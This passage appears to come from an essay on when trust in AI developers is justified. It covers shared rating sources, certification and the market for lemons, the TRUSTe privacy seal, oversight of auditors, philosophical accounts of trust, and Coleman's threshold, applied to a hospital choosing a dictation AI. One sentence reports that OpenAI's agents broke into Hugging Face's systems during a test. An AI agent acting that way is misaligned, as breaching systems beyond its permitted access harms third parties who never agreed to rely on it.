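Real ratings usually fall between these extremes. If the second rater also interviewed former employees, then given what the first rater found, a favourable verdict might still be 1.5 times as likely for a sound supplier as for an unsound one. The odds would then be 4.5 to 1, or about 82%.

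The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index shares sources with other ratings. For the index's domain on safety frameworks, the institute drew on indicators and evidence from SaferAI, a nonprofit that publishes its own ratings of those frameworks. The institute's own reviewers did the scoring, so the two ratings can differ. But if SaferAI overlooked a passage in a company's framework, both ratings might leave it out. The institute also built on records of companies' safety research from the website AI Lab Watch.

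The same problem arises within the Index. Averaging several reviewers' grades reduces the effect of one unusually harsh or generous reviewer, but it can't correct an error in the evidence sheets they all read.

Raters have trouble avoiding shared sources because companies publish so little about their internal practices. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* finds that this lack of disclosure limits all outside assessments of AI companies. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, for instance, relies on what companies disclose. The manager should therefore check where each rating's evidence came from before counting how many ratings agree. A mediocre rating based on hospital pharmacists' error counts may be more useful to her than a fifth expert's reading of the company's own report.

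### Certificates and the market for lemons

A certificate is a simpler cue for buyers than a set of grades. The economic case for certificates comes from Akerlof's market for lemons (bad used cars).

Suppose careful and careless dictation suppliers are equally common. A careful supplier's system is worth $10,000 a month to a hospital and costs $8,000 to provide. A careless supplier's system is worth $4,000 and costs $3,000. Hospitals can't tell them apart, so they will pay at most the average value, $7,000. The careful suppliers would lose $1,000 a month at that price, so they leave. Hospitals realise that only careless suppliers remain, so they pay $4,000, although they would have paid more for a careful one.

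A certificate costing $1,000 a month could rescue this market if only careful suppliers could get it. They could charge $10,000 and keep $1,000 after costs. But a careless supplier with a certificate would keep $6,000, so it has even more reason to want one. If more than one in five careless suppliers got certified, the average value of a certified system would fall below $9,000, careful suppliers could no longer cover their costs, and the market would fail again.

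Papakonstantinou and colleagues want certification to solve this problem for AI. Their proposal, which the Digital Trust Council published in July 2026, sets five requirements. Certification should produce comparable results, cover systems in use and not just models, and measure benefits as well as risks. The certifying body should have no conflict of interest with the AI industry, and buyers should be able to understand the result.

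The proposal has several tiers, like the LEED scheme for green buildings. For the lowest tier, a company could mostly use evidence that responsible developers already produce. Higher tiers would require stronger evidence that a system does some good. The dictation company might have to show that its system seldom gets doses wrong and also that doctors who use it spend more time with patients.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues compared ten existing schemes and standards and found that none required such evidence. They rated only one, the Swiss Digital Trust Label, as strong at giving buyers a usable signal. They also cite a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners. In that survey, 73% thought that companies with better responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. Such investors might well welcome a certificate.

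Papakonstantinou and colleagues concede that certification may change little if buyers choose on price, speed or brand. They propose building it into purchasing rules, insurance prices and investors' checks. SOC 2, a standard for how service companies protect customer data, spread when large buyers began to demand it. Hospitals could likewise demand certification when they buy AI systems.

### What happened with a privacy seal

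Online privacy seals show how certification can fail. In the 2000s, websites could pay a certification body called TRUSTe to display its seal. The economist Benjamin Edelman compared sites with and without it, using data from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested websites for problems such as spam and harmful downloads. In early 2006, 5.4% of the sites with the seal were untrustworthy by this measure, compared with 2.5% of the others.

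The odds that a site was trustworthy were about 39 to 1 without the seal and 18 to 1 with it. The seal was meant to reassure people, but it was actually a warning sign, though only a mild one, since nearly 95% of certified sites were still trustworthy.

Edelman explained the result by adverse selection. TRUSTe did little to verify how sites behaved, so bad sites could get the seal easily, and they had more to gain from reassuring visitors than good sites that people already trusted did. The difference remained when he looked only at complex commercial sites. SiteAdvisor's tests didn't measure exactly what a privacy seal is meant to certify, which weakens the comparison somewhat. A competing seal, BBBOnLine, had somewhat stricter requirements and seemed to be a better guide, which suggests that the problem was lax checking rather than seals in general.

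A label can increase people's trust even if the certifier doesn't check carefully. Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 about certification labels for AI, using the Digital Trust Label as their example. Labels increased participants' trust in AI and willingness to use it, especially when the stakes were high. Magdalena Wischnewski and colleagues (2024) found that seals generally made no difference to trust, except among people who trusted the organisation that issued them.

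Neither study tested whether labels helped people tell good systems from bad ones. The second result is more encouraging, because people who respond to the issuer's reputation might learn to ignore a lax certifier. But they would first have to find out that it was lax, and few website visitors in 2006 would have known how TRUSTe did its checks.

### Who checks the checkers

If the manager relies on a certificate, she needs a reason to trust the certifier. If that reason is a government body's approval, she needs a reason to trust that body, and so on. Papakonstantinou and colleagues accept that companies can capture certifiers. They want independent oversight and regular checks that different certifiers reach consistent results, but the manager would still need a reason to trust whoever did the overseeing.

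In 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed, the United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. An overseer like this doesn't have to repeat every audit. If it rechecks a random fifth of them and an auditor files ten false reports, it has an 89% chance of rechecking at least one. Outsiders then only have to judge one overseer instead of dozens of auditors. But if the overseer is weak or controlled by the firms it inspects, its approval becomes misleading for every auditor. An overseer for AI might also have to recruit its inspectors from the same small group of people who work for developers and evaluators.

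Rival certifiers could instead check one another, so that nobody needs to be at the top. Each would have a reason to expose the others' mistakes, much as researchers gain by finding errors in published work. But they would need access to the evidence. No rival can properly check METR's findings on Anthropic while the most informative evidence remains redacted, unless Anthropic shows it that evidence. Certifiers may also prefer not to expose one another, because a scandal at one could make buyers doubt them all. If companies can choose their certifier, certifiers may even win business by being lenient.

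If auditors had to pay for their errors, the manager wouldn't need to know whether an auditor was honest, only that a false report could cost it more than it gained. If a lenient report brings an auditor $500,000 in future work, and a false one has a 5% chance of being discovered, the auditor would have to expect to pay more than $10 million if caught for the risk to outweigh the gain. Many AI evaluators are small nonprofits that couldn't pay that much. Insurance could cover the damages, and the insurer would then have a financial reason to check the auditor. But auditors who fear lawsuits may write reports so cautious that readers learn little from them.

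The best answer depends on the claim. Liability works fairly well for wrong doses, because pharmacists and patients may notice them and trace them to the system. If the company keeps recordings it promised to delete, probably nobody will notice or sue, so random rechecks by an overseer would be more useful. Rivals are most useful when the evidence is published, such as a test whose recordings anyone can replay. Liability works poorly for a catastrophe, because no auditor or insurer could pay for the damage.

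The manager still has to trust someone under each of these arrangements, but she can test some of the certifier's results herself. She could ask a hospital pharmacist to check the doses in several hundred notes from each certified supplier. If the certifier has approved suppliers whose systems often get doses wrong, she can stop relying on its certificates without knowing how it audits them or who oversees it.

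## How much evidence justified trust requires

If a pharmacist checks 300 notes and finds no wrong doses, the hospital's purchasing manager has better evidence about the dictation company than most customers get. Whether it is enough to justify trusting the company depends partly on what she and the hospital's patients could lose. It also depends on what can justify trust, which philosophers dispute.

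### What counts as a reason to trust

Evidentialists hold that trust is justified only if it rests on evidence that the other party is trustworthy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Russell Hardin as an example. He holds that a rational truster roughly estimates how likely the other party is to be trustworthy and revises the estimate as new evidence comes in.

Hieronymi (2008), in *The Reasons of Trust*, defends a related view using a drama exercise in which someone closes her eyes and falls backwards for others to catch. She may fall because she believes they will catch her, or she may doubt it and fall anyway, perhaps because refusing would hurt their feelings. Hieronymi calls only the first case full-fledged trust, and argues that the more someone has to rely on the value of trusting, the less she trusts. She agrees with evidentialists that the reasons must concern the other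 party's trustworthiness, but doubts that trust rests on "evidence" or probabilities.

Other philosophers think trust properly goes beyond the evidence. Keren's *Trust and Belief* describes the features of trust they cite. If you trust a friend to distribute money to the needy and someone accuses her of embezzling it, you will tend to disbelieve the accusation without weighing the evidence. Thinking too hard about whether to trust someone can also destroy the trust. And people may trust someone in order to make him more trustworthy, as when parents lend an unreliable teenager the car. Keren still thinks trusting someone requires believing she is trustworthy. In his account, this belief also gives the truster reasons not to take certain precautions, which would explain why checking up on a friend seems out of place.

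Victoria McGeer and Philip Pettit argue that trusting someone can make them more responsive. When you show someone that you are counting on them, you give them a reason to do what you expect, and your hope may change how they see themselves. If they are likely to respond this way, trusting them is rational because they will probably prove trustworthy. This view is closer to evidentialism than it first appears, because the truster still needs some grounds to expect that response.

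Simion and Willard-Kyle (2024) think justified trust requires less evidence. They argue that we are entitled by default to trust someone to do what a norm requires of them. We need no positive reasons unless something counts against trusting them.

### From friends to companies

Most of these arguments are more convincing for friends than for companies. You might reasonably trust your brother beyond the evidence because a loving relationship depends on it. Hawley (2014) explores whether friendship gives us reasons to trust that can conflict with the evidence, in *Partiality and prejudice in trusting*. In *Rational Faith*, Dormandy describes faith as a type of trust in relationships that both sides value for their own sake. The manager, however, values her contract with the dictation company for the notes it produces, and would happily switch to a better supplier.

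The manager, who has only met a salesperson twice, also has less excuse for dismissing accusations than someone who refuses to believe that an old friend stole money. That person may be drawing on years of acquaintance, even if he couldn't list the evidence.

McGeer and Pettit's argument applies in part to companies. A contract makes it clear that the hospital is relying on the company, and some of the staff may take pride in deserving that. But a teenager who borrows the family car both knows what her parents are risking and decides how to drive. At a company, those roles can fall to different people, as when the sales staff hear that the hospital trusts them but someone else decides to cut the testing short.

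Pettit also suggests that people honour trust because being trusted shows that others esteem them, and they want to keep that esteem. Companies want esteem too, but they can keep it without testing properly as long as nobody finds out. In Gujarat, environmental auditors often filed false readings when the regulator hardly checked their work. McGeer could fairly reply that lax supervision isn't the same as placing hope in someone. Still, the Gujarat audits give some reason to doubt that companies will behave better when nobody checks them.

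Simion and Willard-Kyle's default applies to companies more easily, because contracts and laws bind them. It seems right for small matters, such as trusting a company to send correct invoices. It offers less protection when breaking the norm is profitable and hard to detect. The philosopher Karen Jones thinks the right default depends on the social climate and the matter in question. After the incidents that AI developers disclosed in 2026, trust is hard to defend as the default on safety.

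Festenstein (2019), in *Political Trust, Commitment and Responsiveness*, argues that in politics, too, it is better to focus on whether people fulfil their commitments than on how responsive they are. Finding out whether a company has fulfilled its commitments takes evidence. Clark holds that different kinds of vulnerability call for different kinds of trust, so we can trust friends on little evidence and still demand evidence from companies.

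### Does verification replace trust?

Another argument accepts that evidence matters but implies that enough of it would put an end to trust:

1. To trust a company to do something, you must be vulnerable to its failing to do it.
2. Verifying that the company does it removes this vulnerability.
3. Therefore, if you have verified what a company does, you don't trust it.

If this is right, audits can make it unnecessary to trust a developer but can never give outsiders a reason to.

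Most philosophers of trust accept premise 1, since someone with a guarantee has no need to trust. Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* describes a further form of trust, in which a person stops questioning whether something will do its job, as a climber does with a rope. This kind of trust seems compatible with checking, since the climber can inspect the rope on the ground and then stop questioning it while she climbs.

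Premise 2 is much weaker, because checking always leaves some uncertainty. Suppose an inspector looks for 50 of the recordings that the dictation company should have deleted and finds that all 50 are gone. If the company had secretly kept 1% of its recordings, there would still be about a 60% chance of this result. If he had looked for every recording, he would know about this month's deletions but not next month's, and he couldn't rule out that someone had made copies. The hospital would also be relying on the inspector not to make mistakes. And no inspection can cover a danger that nobody has thought of yet, so the hospital would still depend on the company's judgement when one appeared.

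Verification therefore usually means the hospital has to trust the company about fewer things, but still about some. Occasionally it replaces trust in the company on a specific point. With a secure enclave, for example, the hospital relies on the chip's manufacturer rather than the company's staff to keep recordings private. The argument is right about this case, but patients have no reason to regret the change.

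Someone might object that checking expresses doubt and is therefore incompatible with trust, even if it leaves the truster vulnerable. Hieronymi imagines that she has agreed to meet you for dinner, and you later learn that all her other friends will be celebrating at her favourite restaurant. You go to meet her anyway, but doubt that she will come. When she does, she can fairly complain that your doubt showed a lack of trust. A supplier has no such complaint against a hospital that asks for its test logs, because the hospital's manager owes more to her patients than to the supplier's feelings.

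The philosopher Annette Baier proposed a moral test for trust. A trust relationship fails the test if one party would stop trusting the other after learning what the other relies on to keep the relationship going. If the company keeps the hospital's trust only because the manager hasn't seen the test logs, that trust fails the test, and she loses nothing worth having if reading the logs ends it.

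### Five conditions for trusting a developer

For trust in an AI developer on a particular matter to be justified, it should meet five conditions:

1. The truster has evidence about that matter.
2. She can assess the evidence, or has a sound reason to defer to someone who can.
3. Enough of the evidence is independent of the company that it would probably look different if the company were untrustworthy.
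4. She hasn't ignored evidence against the company.
5. The evidence is recent enough to describe the company she would be relying on now.

If a clinic director learns that the company encrypts its recordings well and concludes that it must also test doses well, his trust in the testing fails the condition of relevance. Different teams may handle encryption and testing. His trust would be unjustified even if the testing were excellent.

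A hospital board member isn't competent to judge the company's error log if a 0.2% error rate reassures him only because he doesn't know that the best systems get 0.02% of doses wrong. He could justifiably defer to a pharmacist who knows the field, but not to a salesperson just because she answers questions confidently. In *Whom Do We Trust?*, Banu observes that people often judge professionals by cues such as appearance and decisiveness, or by diplomas and certificates, and thinks that scarce, indirect information is better than none. That isn't true of every certificate. The TRUSTe privacy seal turned out to be a mild warning sign, so website visitors who found it reassuring were worse off than those who knew nothing about it.

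An investor might trust a company because three journalists wrote favourable articles about it, all based on its press briefing. Her trust fails the independence condition, because a careless company could have given the same briefing. The condition doesn't rule out all evidence from the company. Its own test log, for example, can be useful if an outsider has checked part of it against the original recordings.

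Suppose a ward reports three wrong doses in a week, and the manager blames the doctors' pronunciation without listening to the recordings. She has ignored counter-evidence. If she listened and found that the doctors had said the wrong doses, she could reasonably continue to trust the company. Even Simion and Willard-Kyle, who don't require positive reasons for trust, allow it by default only when nothing counts against it. So they could accept this condition while rejecting the others.

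A two-year-old audit of version 5 of an AI system is too old for a hospital to rely on if its doctors now use version 8 and the head of testing has left. Evidence about who owns the company can be older than evidence about its software settings, because the settings change faster.

Meeting all five conditions doesn't guarantee that trust is well placed, as the case of the health official misled by forged test results shows.

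A patient doesn't have to study the dictation company to be justified in trusting it. She can defer to the hospital if she has good reason to think that someone there has checked. Her reason would be poor if the hospital had relied on the company's reputation among patients. Because people can defer in this way, the conditions are less demanding than they may seem, even if, as Baier thought, our reasons for trust are often too many and too varied for us to consider them all consciously.

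### How the stakes set the threshold

Even good evidence may be too weak to justify a dangerous decision. In *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, the sociologist James Coleman treats placing trust as a kind of bet. In one of his examples, a Norwegian shipowner telephones Hambros, a London merchant bank, because he needs £200,000 within half an hour to get his ship released from an Amsterdam shipyard. The manager arranges the payment within minutes, without a contract.

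Coleman's rule compares three quantities. The probability that the other party is trustworthy is *p*. *G* is what the truster gains if the trust is well placed, and *L* is what she loses if it isn't, both compared with not relying on the other party at all. Relying is worthwhile if the expected gain, *p* × *G*, exceeds the expected loss, (1 − *p*) × *L*. Rearranging this gives:

*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*)

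If Hambros expected to earn £10,000 from the shipowner's future business, for instance, the manager would have to be more than 95% sure of getting the £200,000 back.

Bayes' rule converts the threshold into a minimum strength of evidence. The last two columns below give the likelihood ratio a truster's evidence must exceed, first if she starts at even odds and then if she thinks only one firm in ten is trustworthy.

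| Loss if trust is misplaced (gain = 1) | Required probability | Required likelihood ratio from even odds | Required ratio if one firm in ten is trustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 50% | 1 | 9 |
| **9** | 90% | 9 | 81 |
| **99** | 99% | 99 | 891 |

The pharmacist's 300 notes are strong evidence by this standard. Suppose each note contains one dose, and that properly tested systems get 0.1% of doses wrong while badly tested ones get 2% wrong. Finding no errors in 300 notes is then about 318 times as likely with a properly tested system. If the manager starts at even odds, this result raises her confidence that the company tests properly to 99.7%, which meets even the highest threshold in the table. If she starts by thinking that only one firm in ten tests properly, it raises her confidence to 97%, which falls short of that threshold. The pharmacist has also checked only the current version,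 so the manager knows much less about how the company will test the next one.

Coleman's rule helps settle the dispute about reasons for trust, at least for companies. The benefits of trusting, such as an emergency patient's calm, count towards *G*. They can make it sensible to rely on someone, but they aren't evidence that he is trustworthy. The value of *p* depends on the evidence and on any effect that trusting him has on his conduct. A manager can therefore be justified in thinking a company is probably trustworthy and still be right not to rely on it.

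The rule depends on accurate estimates of *G* and *L*, and the party asking for trust can influence these. *A perceptional view of the Coleman model of trust* describes how recruiters for network marketing schemes tell stories that make costs look like benefits, including the cost of recruiting one's own friends and family. A salesperson who tells the manager that competing hospitals are already saving millions is similarly trying to raise her estimate of *G*, so she should get that figure from somebody else.

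### Customers, regulators and people who never chose

A health regulator may have to decide whether to let the company sell its system nationwide without an inspection. That decision affects far more patients than any one hospital's, but this alone doesn't raise the threshold, because if the gain and the loss are both 200 times as large, their ratio is the same.

The regulator's threshold is higher mainly because the regulator has a better alternative. A hospital that can't inspect the company may have to choose between relying on it and going without the system. The regulator can inspect the company first, so skipping the inspection saves only the time and money it would take. If the hospital would lose nine times as much from misplaced trust as it would gain from well-placed trust, it needs to be 90% confident. If the regulator would lose 99 times as much as it would gain, it needs to be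 99% confident.

Mistakes may also be harder for a regulator to reverse. A hospital that notices wrong doses can change supplier, but by then most of the country's hospitals might depend on the system. Coleman's rule also assumes that the truster is indifferent to risk, meaning that a small chance of a huge loss is no worse than a certain loss of the same expected size. This is reasonable for a bank making many loans. A regulator judging a developer whose model could contribute to a catastrophe has good reason to ask for more certainty than the formula requires.

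The manager is also putting patients at risk. If the company tests badly, the hospital may have to pay compensation, but a patient may die. Suppose the hospital would gain 1 from a good system and lose 3 from a mistake. If she counts only the hospital's gains and losses, she needs to be 75% confident in the company's testing. If the full loss, including the harm to patients, is 19, she needs to be 95% confident. She should use the full loss, so if she is 86% confident, she should refuse the contract, even though the first calculation would have led her to sign it.

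Even the second calculation could favour an arrangement in which the hospital gets all the gains and patients bear most of the losses. The hospital should therefore tell patients that it uses the system and let them refuse where it can. Some people don't have that option. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test, although Hugging Face hadn't chosen to rely on OpenAI to contain them. People in this position need a public authority to set the threshold for them, since the developer has an interest in setting it low.

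### What to do below the threshold

Suppose the manager is 86% confident that the company will test its next version properly, but needs to be 95% confident. Coleman points out that people look for information to move their estimate away from the point where they could decide either way. New evidence would take her past 95% if it had a likelihood ratio above about 3.1 and was independent of what she already knew. If she can't get such evidence, she has several other options.

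| Response | When it fits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrower trust** | The evidence is good enough for some uses | Staff may gradually start using the system for others |
| **Suspended judgement** | The evidence is weak in both directions, and waiting costs little | The hospital goes without the system |
| **Distrust** | There is evidence of incompetence, ill will or dishonesty | If it is mistaken, the hospital shuts out a good supplier |
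| **Safeguards that reduce the loss** | Someone other than the company can catch its mistakes | They cost money and may become less effective |

The manager could let doctors use the system for appointment letters but not for prescriptions. An error in a letter might send a patient to the wrong building, which is much less harmful than an error in a prescription, so 86% could easily be enough.

The manager could also wait without distrusting the company. D'Cruz, in *Trust and Distrust*, distinguishes distrust from an agnostic attitude of "wait and see", and notes that distrust usually comes with feelings such as insecurity, cynicism, contempt or fear. Declining to rely on someone isn't always a form of distrust either, since you might not ask a colleague for help because she is busy. The manager thinks the company will probably test properly, so it would be odd for her to distrust it, but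 she isn't confident enough to risk her patients' health.

Distrust needs its own evidence. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hawley thinks we distrust someone when we believe she has a commitment but don't rely on her to meet it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives D'Cruz's counterexample of a financier who buys insurance against borrowers defaulting. He believes they are committed to repaying and doesn't rely on them to do so, but he doesn't seem to distrust them. D'Cruz thinks distrust also involves seeing someone as malevolent, incompetent or lacking integrity. How far the distrust should extend depends partly on which of these applies. If the manager learned that the company's testers didn't know how to test doses, she would have little reason to doubt what the company says about deleting recordings. But if she learned that managers had falsified the test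 log, she should doubt almost everything they have told her.

Safeguards can make it worthwhile to rely on a company without any new evidence about it. Suppose a pharmacist checks every dose against the recording before a patient receives the drug, and this catches nine out of ten errors. If all of the loss comes from wrong doses, the checks reduce it from 19 to 1.9. Checking also takes 0.2 off the gain and adds 0.2 to the loss, which makes the gain 0.8 and the loss 2.1. The threshold therefore falls from 95% to about 72%, which is below the manager's 86%.

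This works only while the pharmacist stays alert. After months without an error, she may start skimming. If she caught fewer than about 75% of errors, the threshold would rise above 86% again. The hospital could test her by occasionally inserting a wrong dose and stopping it before it reached a patient. A warning from the dictation system would be a worse safeguard, because a company that tests its transcription badly may test its warnings badly too.

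Citizens have fewer options than the hospital because they can't stop depending on a frontier developer's precautions, but they can press for laws that require inspections. The philosopher Meena Krishnamurthy, drawing on the writings of Martin Luther King Jr., argues that distrust can be valuable in a democracy because it moves people to resist tyranny. She defines distrust as a confident belief that others won't act justly, whether out of fear, ignorance or something else. King's distrust of white moderates didn't depend on thinking that they meant harm. Citizens could likewise distrust a developer they consider well-meaning but too afraid of its competitors to delay a dangerous release.
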